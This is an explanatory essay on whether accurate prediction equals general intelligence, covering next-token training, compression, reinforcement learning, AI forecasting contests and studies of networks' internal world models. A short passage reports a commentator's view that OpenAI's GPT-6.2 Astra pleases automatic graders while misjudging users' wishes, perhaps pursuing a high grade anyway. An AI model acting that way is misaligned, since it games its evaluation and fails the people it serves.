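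A simpler way to reward learning is to score every prediction from the very first observation and add up the results. The statistician Philip Dawid called this approach "prequential" in 1984. Imagine a series of 100 yes-or-no outcomes that follow a hidden pattern. Three predictors each give both answers an even chance, at a cost of 1 bit each time, until they know the pattern, and are right with certainty afterwards:

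| Predictor | Outcomes 1–5 | Outcomes 6–50 | Outcomes 51–100 | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the pattern after 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Sees the pattern after 50 | −5 | −45 | 0 | −50 |
| Knew the pattern already | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two would look equally good if they were tested only on the last 50 outcomes, but their total losses show that one learned ten times as fast. So the identity claim can accommodate much of Chollet's objection if "accurate prediction" means accuracy over the whole course of learning. Solomonoff's predictor is the extreme case, because its total loss on a simple pattern stays small however long the sequence gets.

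The total leaves out prior knowledge. In the third row of the table, the predictor that already knew the pattern has the best score but has learned nothing. One solution is to add the length of whatever the predictor started with to its total. For example, a stored pattern might take 30 bits, while a general learner might take 10,000 bits to write down and lose another 10 bits on each new pattern. For one pattern, the total is 30 bits for storing the answer and 10,010 for learning it. For 1,000 different patterns, the totals are 30,000 and 20,000. The learner has the lower total once there are more than 500 patterns, so a wide enough range of tasks can distinguish learning from stored answers. But nobody knows how many bits of prior knowledge a newborn child has. Chollet's practical answer was to design puzzles that need only basic ideas he expected all people to share, such as objects and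 counting.

Choosing what to observe is a harder problem for the predictive measure. The three predictors saw the same outcomes, but a scientist or a child decides what to look at next. Suppose Anna and Ben each have to find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. Anna halves the range each time. She can't predict the answers, so she loses about 1 bit on each, and after ten questions she has lost about 10 bits and knows the number. Ben asks whether it is 1, then whether it is 2, and so on, confidently predicting "no" each time. If he is right all ten times, he loses less than 0.02 bits in total but still has 990 numbers left. Adding up the scores makes Ben look far better because, like an agent that stays in a dark room, he chose observations that were easy to predict and taught him little.

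An examiner can correct for this by asking both of them the same new questions afterwards, such as whether the number is even. Anna will know, while Ben will have to guess. A fair test of prediction therefore has to ask about things the learner didn't choose, after giving everyone the same chance to explore. The result will then depend on both how well each person explored and how well they drew conclusions from what they found. Anna needed to foresee which question would tell her most, which supports the view that choosing good questions is itself a matter of prediction. But Ben could have worked this out too if anyone had asked him to compare the two questions, and he went wrong because he never considered hers.

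### Learning by exploring

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has built a test that requires systems to explore on their own. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to find out what actions do, work out what counts as winning and then win. People can solve all the environments. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers the score.

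A model's score on a test like this also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the contents of the screen, carries out its moves and manages what it can look back at. Using the same harness for every model makes the comparison between models fairer, since otherwise a company could raise its model's score by improving the harness. But someone who wants to know whether any machine can learn these games as efficiently as people should look at the whole system. People may take notes, and we still attribute the intelligence to them rather than to the notebook. By Chollet's own standard, the important question is whether the software brings in knowledge of the games. Better management of past observations would help with almost any long task, so it is less suspicious than hints about the rules.

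Chollet's objection that skill can come from extensive practice applies even to a test of exploration. Keeping the test games private prevents a developer from training a model on them, but not on thousands of similar games. A high score then shows that the system learns this kind of game quickly, but not how much practice it needed beforehand. The same is true of a high score by a person who has played video games for 20 years.

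ARC-AGI-3 grades actions and not forecasts, so it could test the identity claim only if it were modified. In a modified version, the system would state what it expected to happen before each move, and at the end every system would answer the same questions about how the game works. If the systems with the best answers always needed the fewest moves to win, that would support the identity claim. It would count against the claim if two systems understood the rules equally well after equal exploration, but one kept winning in fewer moves.

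## Did training machines to predict make them generally intelligent?

The most capable AI systems began as language models, which first learn to predict text. They are the closest thing to a direct test of the prediction claim, and Agüera y Arcas's case for the identity claim depends mostly on them. But the test is imperfect because developers now add other kinds of training afterwards, and researchers disagree about which abilities come from which kind of training.

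### Predicting the next word

Developers split an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A training program uses the log score to grade the probability given to the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that probability higher. After training on trillions of tokens, the network is called a "base model". Another program uses it to write by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

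A model can predict some tokens from word statistics alone. "Kingdom" often follows "United", whatever the text is about. But having learned what heat does to ice cream helps a model continue the sentence "She left the ice cream on the hot stove, and when she came back it had".

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the more ambitious example of a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective names the murderer. To predict that name well, a model has to work out who did it. Sutskever argued that text is a product of the world people write about, so a good enough predictor of text has to learn about that world.

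The example is persuasive about what perfect prediction would require, but it is weaker evidence of what training will achieve, because solving the murder hardly affects the score. If there are four equally plausible suspects, a model that gives each of them 25% scores −2 bits on the name, and one that has solved the case scores 0. A good model might lose several hundred thousand bits over a 100,000-word novel, so the solution improves its total by less than a thousandth of one percent. It gains far more from learning spelling, grammar and the author's favourite phrases. A model can therefore become a very good predictor on average before it learns to follow a plot.

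### Why prediction is compression

People often describe next-word training as learning to compress text. Suppose someone wants to send a daily weather report in as few bits as possible, and the chances are 1/2 for sun, 1/4 for cloud, 1/8 for rain and 1/8 for snow. They could use these codes:

| Weather | Probability | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
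| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average report takes 1.75 bits. Someone who thought all four equally likely would use 2 bits for every report. In every row, the length is log₂(1/p), which is the log score without its minus sign, so the better forecaster sends shorter messages on average.

A method called arithmetic coding does the same for any probabilities:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1, and give each possible first word a slice as wide as its probability.
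2. Keep the slice belonging to the actual first word, and divide it among the possible second words in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the text, then send a number that lies inside the final slice.

If three words have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, the final slice is 0.01 wide. Identifying it takes about log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole message. The receiver runs the same predictor, finds which slice the number falls in at each step, and recovers the words. A compressor can also serve as a predictor, because storing a text in L bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−L.

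Strictly, the receiver also needs a copy of the predictor. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which is a lot to send with a short text. The extra data per page becomes negligible only for a very large amount of text, so experiments usually leave the model's size out. They measure how well a model predicts new text, not how briefly anyone could describe that text from scratch.

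### Do better predictors have more ability?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested 31 public language models. They collected web pages, computer code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them, about 100 million characters of each, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode the text. They compared this with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean that scores rose in an exact straight line as the number of bits fell. A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about 3 percentage points, and the same line fit models with quite different internal designs.

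The text had to match the skill being tested. For example, compressing web pages was a much weaker guide to mathematical ability than compressing mathematics papers. Huang and colleagues also removed one family of models from the mathematics results because it had probably seen some of the test questions. They tested only base models that were already reasonably capable, and only on passages of up to 1,900 tokens. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that such work treats code as ordinary language, although code has strict rules and explicitly defined abstractions.

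There are two further reasons not to treat this correlation as proof of the identity claim. On at least one benchmark, Huang and colleagues counted a model's answer as whichever option it gave the highest probability of following the question, so the test of ability was itself a test of text prediction. Larger models with more training also tend to do better at everything, which could produce the correlation even if some abilities didn't depend on predicting text.

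OpenAI relies on a similar relationship. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He calls the measure log-perplexity. It is the average loss per token on text the model hasn't seen, in this case mainly OpenAI's own code. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, we can convert it into the typical probability a model gave to the correct token:

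| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

Small differences in loss go with large differences in ability, as the detective novel example suggests. Once a model has learned nearly everything that is easy to predict, most of what remains is hard. But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without reducing its perplexity.

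Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this concession matters a lot, because OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that time must therefore have come from elsewhere. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Some of the flat stretch could be a measurement artifact, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and had little unseen text to test on. If accuracy means loss on text, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close to a counterexample to the identity claim, because they predicted about equally well but GPT-5.2 could do far more.

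Comparisons with people also complicate the link between prediction and intelligence. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites 2022 research which found that language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token of web text. Hardly anyone would say that those models were more intelligent than the people they beat. The models had memorized more, and most of what a person needs to predict isn't web text.

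An advocate of the identity claim should therefore give up text loss as the measure. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to the correct answer to a hard problem if it has to answer at once, and 90% after reasoning for a few pages. Its base-2 log score on the answer improves from −4.3 to −0.15. Reasoning has made it much better at predicting the answer, which is what matters here, even though its average loss on a large body of text hasn't changed.

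### A puzzle that next-word training can't teach

Yann LeCun and other critics argue that next-word predictors can't plan because their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the deeper question is whether next-word training always produces a good predictor in the first place. In their view, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has learned a good plan and only sometimes fails to carry it out, so a program that checks its work and backs up after a mistake could correct it.

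The test is a simple maze. Several paths lead out from a central point, and none branches. The network gets a shuffled list of the connections, such as "17 leads to 42", along with the start and the goal, and must write out the route. The only real decision is which path to take. The easy way to choose is to trace the path backwards from the goal, since only one connection leads to each point.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these mazes until they reproduced every training answer. On new mazes of the same shape, the networks did no better than guessing. On mazes with five paths, they succeeded about a fifth of the time.

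Next-word training causes this failure by showing the network the earlier parts of the correct answer. When the network learns to predict the fourth point on the route, it is given the correct first three, so it only needs to look up where the third one leads. It quickly learns to do this for every point except the first, and further training on those points teaches it nothing more. Only the first point still requires planning. To choose it correctly, the network would have to discover the whole chain of backward look-ups at once, because a partly correct chain gives no better answer than a guess.

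They call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Several experiments support the explanation. A network given a wrong first step nearly always followed that path to the end. Even small networks learned the task when trained to write the route backwards, so that no step required planning. Hiding the earlier steps during training also worked, though only for some of the easier mazes.

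The average loss would barely reflect the failure. With five paths of 100 steps each, a network that guesses the first step has a loss of 2.3 bits on that step and zero on the rest. The average is 0.023 bits per step, which looks excellent even though the network takes the wrong path 80% of the time.

This refutes the assumption that training on prediction always leads to accurate prediction. It doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, because a network that predicted the first step accurately would solve the maze. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the resulting debate about whether the same limitation affects harder kinds of planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that it affects fiction writing. An author usually decides on the secret in a character's past before writing the conflict it will resolve. A model that sees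 the secret before it has to predict the resolution can learn to deduce the resolution from the secret without learning to plan the story. If so, it might solve the murder in Sutskever's example and still be unable to plot a good murder mystery.

Current systems may not have the same weakness. The largest network in the experiment was GPT-2, from 2019, and none of the networks could write out intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning model can use a scratchpad to trace the path back from the goal, then write it in the right order. This turns the maze into the version that even small networks learned.

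### Traces of the training

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether next-word training still affects language models when people use them for other tasks. (Autoregression means predicting each item from those before it.) They expected models to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. Decoding a cipher is one such task, because a coded message has only one correct decoding. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. They found similar effects across eleven tasks with GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

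*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a model's attempt at decoding favours an unusual word over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in that position in ordinary text. The combined odds are 25 to 1 in favour of the common word. Weighing the evidence this way makes sense when reading smudged handwriting, because the writer probably did use the common word, but it leads to the wrong answer in a cipher exercise with deliberately odd messages.

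A model that could decode with certainty wouldn't have this problem, because it would give the right answer however unlikely the text was. So the result applies to imperfect predictors, whose mistakes lean towards whatever was common in their training. This bias is a handicap in unfamiliar situations, where general intelligence matters most. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely. Current models are far more capable than o1, so its results are a poor guide to how large the effect is now.

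### What did reinforcement learning add?

The AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI made o1 and its successors by taking a base model and giving it reinforcement learning on problems that a program could grade automatically, along with further training on high-quality examples. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the ones that reach the correct answer more likely.

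Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen by 6. This difference probably exaggerates the contribution of reinforcement learning, because companies that concentrate on reasoning models have less reason to improve the other kind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, roughly when companies began to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

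Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

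Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and can no longer solve the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves both almost every time, while the trained model solves only the first, so the average falls from 99% to 50%.

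Yue and colleagues found a pattern like this across several families of models. Reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent, but the base model could already produce the reasoning that led to them. The trained models could also no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solved.

"Present" is a weak standard, though. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce every proof ever written, but so would random typing. Even with 256 attempts, a model can succeed by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include it 23% of the time. A 2% chance of success is also much more useful when the user can check the answers. Someone with a program that checks proofs can run the model until one passes, but someone who needs medical advice can't tell which of fifty answers is the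 good one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way past the limit. Its method finds problems that a model can barely solve or can't solve, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to reinforce the new ways of reasoning. This raised success rates with both one attempt and 256 attempts, for models from three different families. The result conflicts with Yue and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because some of the gains came from the teacher. Both results fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning a model already produces occasionally, and needs help to reach reasoning the model almost never produces.

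If reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, that supports the prediction claim. The base model learned to continue text as any writer might, including careless or mistaken writers. It could already produce the correct solution, but it wasn't trained to favor that solution over a mistaken one. Reinforcement learning then supplied something like a goal, which fits the sufficiency claim.

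If training by trial and error adds new abilities, then predicting text was not enough to make machines as capable as they are, and Agüera y Arcas's account of their success is incomplete. Accurate prediction plus goals could still be sufficient for general intelligence, since that claim doesn't depend on how the predictor became accurate. A model that has learned by trial and error which lines of reasoning tend to succeed has learned something close to a value function, as the chess programs did.

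Reinforcement learning can also give a model a goal that nobody intended. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an automatic grader would like, but often misjudges what its user wants. If this one commentator's assessment is right, Astra may be bad at predicting what people want, which would be strange for such a good predictor. Or it may predict their wishes well enough and pursue a high grade anyway.

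### Forecasting the news

Predicting the next word is an odd kind of prediction, but language models can also forecast events, and they have recently caught up with some of the best human forecasters. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. The benchmark compares models with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, expert human forecasters were clearly ahead of the best model.

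The gap had narrowed by October 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. (Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.) In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Many of those questions concern one-off events.

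Failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equal. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with people for autumn 2026.

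*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that forecasters answering the market questions are given the current market price, already a good forecast. As of August 2026, 442 of the forecasters tested had done worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none had demonstrably done better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A program that repeated the price would therefore have beaten most of the forecasters with no knowledge of the world.

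Live contests don't depend on an old human baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup doesn't test forecasts over several years.

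These systems do more than predict. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant and combines forecasts from several models. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that good prediction involves steering. Using forecasts well seems to be a further skill. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, although his firm's system didn't reach the top five in the Metaculus Cup. Luck and different questions may explain some of the difference in results, but a trader also has to decide which bets to make and how much to stake.

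If accurate prediction makes a system capable, the models that forecast best should also be best at long, complicated tasks. Both abilities have improved together. The Institute found that models' Brier scores were falling by about 0.016 a year, and the length of task that models can complete has also grown quickly. But this is weak evidence, because nearly everything about these models has improved over the same period. Comparing models from the same time is more informative. The best forecaster in the Institute's October 2025 sample was GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, even though reasoning models had been setting the records on Epoch's index for a year. Perhaps broad knowledge matters more for forecasting, and practice at reasoning matters more for long tasks. A proper test would compare many models on both forecasting and long tasks, without the search tools that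 make some forecasting systems better than the models inside them.

These contests mostly leave out forecasts of what would follow from each possible action, which are the ones an agent needs most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs of about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, for the same reason as the barometer. Voters may choose a party because the economy is already in trouble, in which case the party's victory would predict a crash without causing it.

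## Can something predict accurately without understanding?

A common objection to the prediction account is that it leaves out understanding. Someone might correctly forecast that a bridge will collapse without knowing anything about bridges, and many people think intelligence lies in the knowledge rather than the forecast. Philosophers have supported this objection with imaginary machines that predict or converse perfectly. More recently, computer scientists have tested whether real neural networks that predict well also understand what they predict.

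### An oracle that explains nothing

The physicist David Deutsch described the purest case of prediction without understanding in *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but never explains anything. Deutsch argues that we would still need science as much as ever, so prediction can't be its only purpose. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could predict how the ship would perform, but it couldn't produce the design. If it predicted that the ship would explode on takeoff, we would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work before we could prevent the explosion. The oracle would replace laboratories and test flights, but not theories. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives us the result of any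 experiment we carry out but no explanation.

Deutsch allows that for a few purposes, such as weather forecasting, a perfect oracle might be almost as good as a theory. But real forecasts are incomplete, and explanations help people fill the gaps. Given a forecast of wind tomorrow, for example, he would take more precautions if the cause were a distant hurricane than if it were a nearby area of high pressure.

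He also denies that summarizing predictions turns them into understanding. A formula for the planets' positions is easier to remember than the astronomical archives, and it also covers future positions. But in his view, someone who memorizes the formula understands the planets no better than someone who memorizes the archives. General relativity does add understanding, because it explains gravity by the curvature of space and time.

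### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses sensibly for an hour without any thought. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in that time in which one of them always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply it gives.

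If there were only 100 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries. Stored at one silicon atom per entry, they would weigh more than 400 billion tonnes. Block considers a much larger estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the list's size doesn't matter because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

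Everyday judgements of intelligence also depend on how someone achieves a result. Block imagines a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knew his method would call him a brilliant player, even though his moves are excellent.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is a capacity to behave sensibly, but his argument also counts against the identity claim. A large enough lookup table could store correct predictions instead of replies, and the identity claim would then imply that the table is as intelligent as the best scientist. The obvious remedy is to require that an intelligent system work with limited storage. Block answers that anyone who adds this requirement concedes his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system.

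Block also thinks the requirement wouldn't be enough. He imagines a computer that stores no conversations but calculates the motion of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. He thinks this computer isn't intelligent either, because it is computing the paths of particles and not doing philosophy. This example is much weaker, because the simulation would have to reproduce whatever your brain does to arrive at its answers. If intelligence depends on the right kind of internal processing, as he believes, the simulation seems to include it.

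### Good orbits, bad physics

An experiment has since tested Deutsch's distinction between having a formula for the planets' motion and understanding it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers forecast their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's law.

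Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points.

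Even after further training on thousands of simulated systems, the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's answers for each of five samples. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. When they repeated the procedure with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

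That comparison is somewhat unfair. A light planet follows the same path around a heavy star whatever its mass, but the force on it doubles if its mass doubles. So a network could predict the path perfectly without having enough information to work out the force. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force readings from each test system in the extra training. One reading is enough to calculate the others with Newton's law, since the force at twice the distance is a quarter as strong. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' paths. The resulting formula was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance.

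Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which they trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple combination of masses, relative positions and velocities. A system that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to treat two situations alike when these properties are alike. The copies often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

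The same study also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the force at the other positions. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much more capable models have since replaced these three, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

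### Directions from an impossible map

An earlier study shows more clearly how good predictions can hide a bad model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used records of taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned journeys into directions such as "north" and "east", and trained neural networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random drives.

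All three networks gave valid directions for at least 96% of new journeys, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues could also read the taxi's current intersection from a network's internal activity more than 90% of the time. But when they tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They also drew a map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes can't explain the result.

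Detours showed why the map mattered. At each turn, there was some chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with the legal turn it considered least likely. For the second network, the share of valid journeys fell as follows:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid journeys |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% |

The routes in its training data averaged about 50 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 40% of journeys that long would include at least one, so a single detour probably ruined most of the journeys that had one. The network trained on random drives handled detours much better, presumably because its training data included many places that no sensible route would pass through.

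Vafa and colleagues use a game to show how almost perfect predictions can come from such a bad map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that always considers all seven columns equally likely has no information about the board. Yet its suggestions are legal in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only if the column is full. They also prove that a network would have the correct model if it correctly predicted the possible next steps after every possible sequence. So, as in the maze experiment, the average score was almost perfect despite a serious failure.

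### A board inside the network

Other research has found networks with much better internal models. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping any of the opponent's discs that they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but the researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that when they altered this activity to represent a different board state, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly, which showed that it was using its internal representation of the board to choose them.

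In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the network uses a simpler code. It labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move, and the researchers could control the network's moves by simple arithmetic on these labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

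The taxi study also examined two versions of Othello-GPT. Both did equally well on the usual tests, but when the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the one trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. As with the taxis, more varied training seems to have produced a better model, much as we would expect from the theorems about general agents.

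In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues found that even networks that nearly always suggested legal Othello moves didn't rely on the full board when learning new tasks from a few examples. They tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Learning to predict moves still helped one network judge which colour had more discs. With further training, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network of the same design that had never learned to predict moves.

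These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because Othello-GPT can represent the board and use that representation to choose legal moves without using it for everything else. So reading a fact from a network's activity is weaker evidence of understanding than seeing the network use that fact in an unfamiliar task.

### Understanding as better prediction

Defenders of the prediction account can answer the objection like this:

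1. People who understand how something works can predict what would happen if someone intervened to change it, as opposed to what usually happens when nobody does.
2. They can also predict what will happen in circumstances they haven't met before.
3. They do this with a modest stock of knowledge, without storing an answer for every case.
4. The taxi networks failed to predict which turns were possible after a detour, and the orbit network failed to predict forces. Block's machine needs an impossible amount of storage.
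5. So what these systems lack is accurate prediction over a wide enough range, or the ability to achieve it with reasonable storage.

This reply is convincing for the networks, since the critics themselves detected the lack of understanding by finding wrong predictions. It is also testable here, because the researchers decided beforehand which predictions a system that had learned the correct model should get right.

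Block's machine is a counterexample to the simplest form of the identity claim. With unlimited storage, its table would answer as accurately as a person, so a limit on storage is a separate requirement from accuracy. That requirement isn't arbitrary, though, because anything of practical size needs compact knowledge to handle new cases. For example, a method of multiplying works on numbers larger than those in a memorized table of products.

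The same point weakens Deutsch's argument about the formula. Someone who has memorized only a formula for planetary positions can't say what would happen if a passing star disturbed the orbits, or how far a cannonball would travel on the Moon. Newton's theory covers both. So this person may seem to lack understanding because the formula applies to too few kinds of situations, even though it makes infinitely many predictions.

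### Explaining and predicting

Philosophers had already debated whether explanation is just prediction after the event. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. For example, if someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass. Anyone who had known all this could have predicted the drop. But "the car overturned because a tyre burst" is an incomplete explanation, because knowing that a tyre burst wouldn't have been enough to predict the accident.

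Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ in whether we make the deduction before or after the event. This became known as the symmetry thesis, which Suchting (1967) separated into two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example is the best-known objection to the claim that predictions can serve as explanations. Suppose the sun is at a height where shadows are twice as long as the objects that cast them. We can deduce from a 10-metre pole that its shadow is 20 metres long, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. The same law lets us deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length just as accurately, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall.

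The defender's reply works well for this case. If we cut the pole in half, the shadow will shrink to 10 metres. If we shorten the shadow by shining a lamp on the far end, the pole will stay the same length. Someone who understands shadows can predict this difference, but knowing only that the two lengths go together isn't enough. The flagpole case therefore shows that explaining a fact takes more than predicting it from another fact. But if prediction includes predicting the results of interventions, the case doesn't show that explanation requires anything besides prediction.

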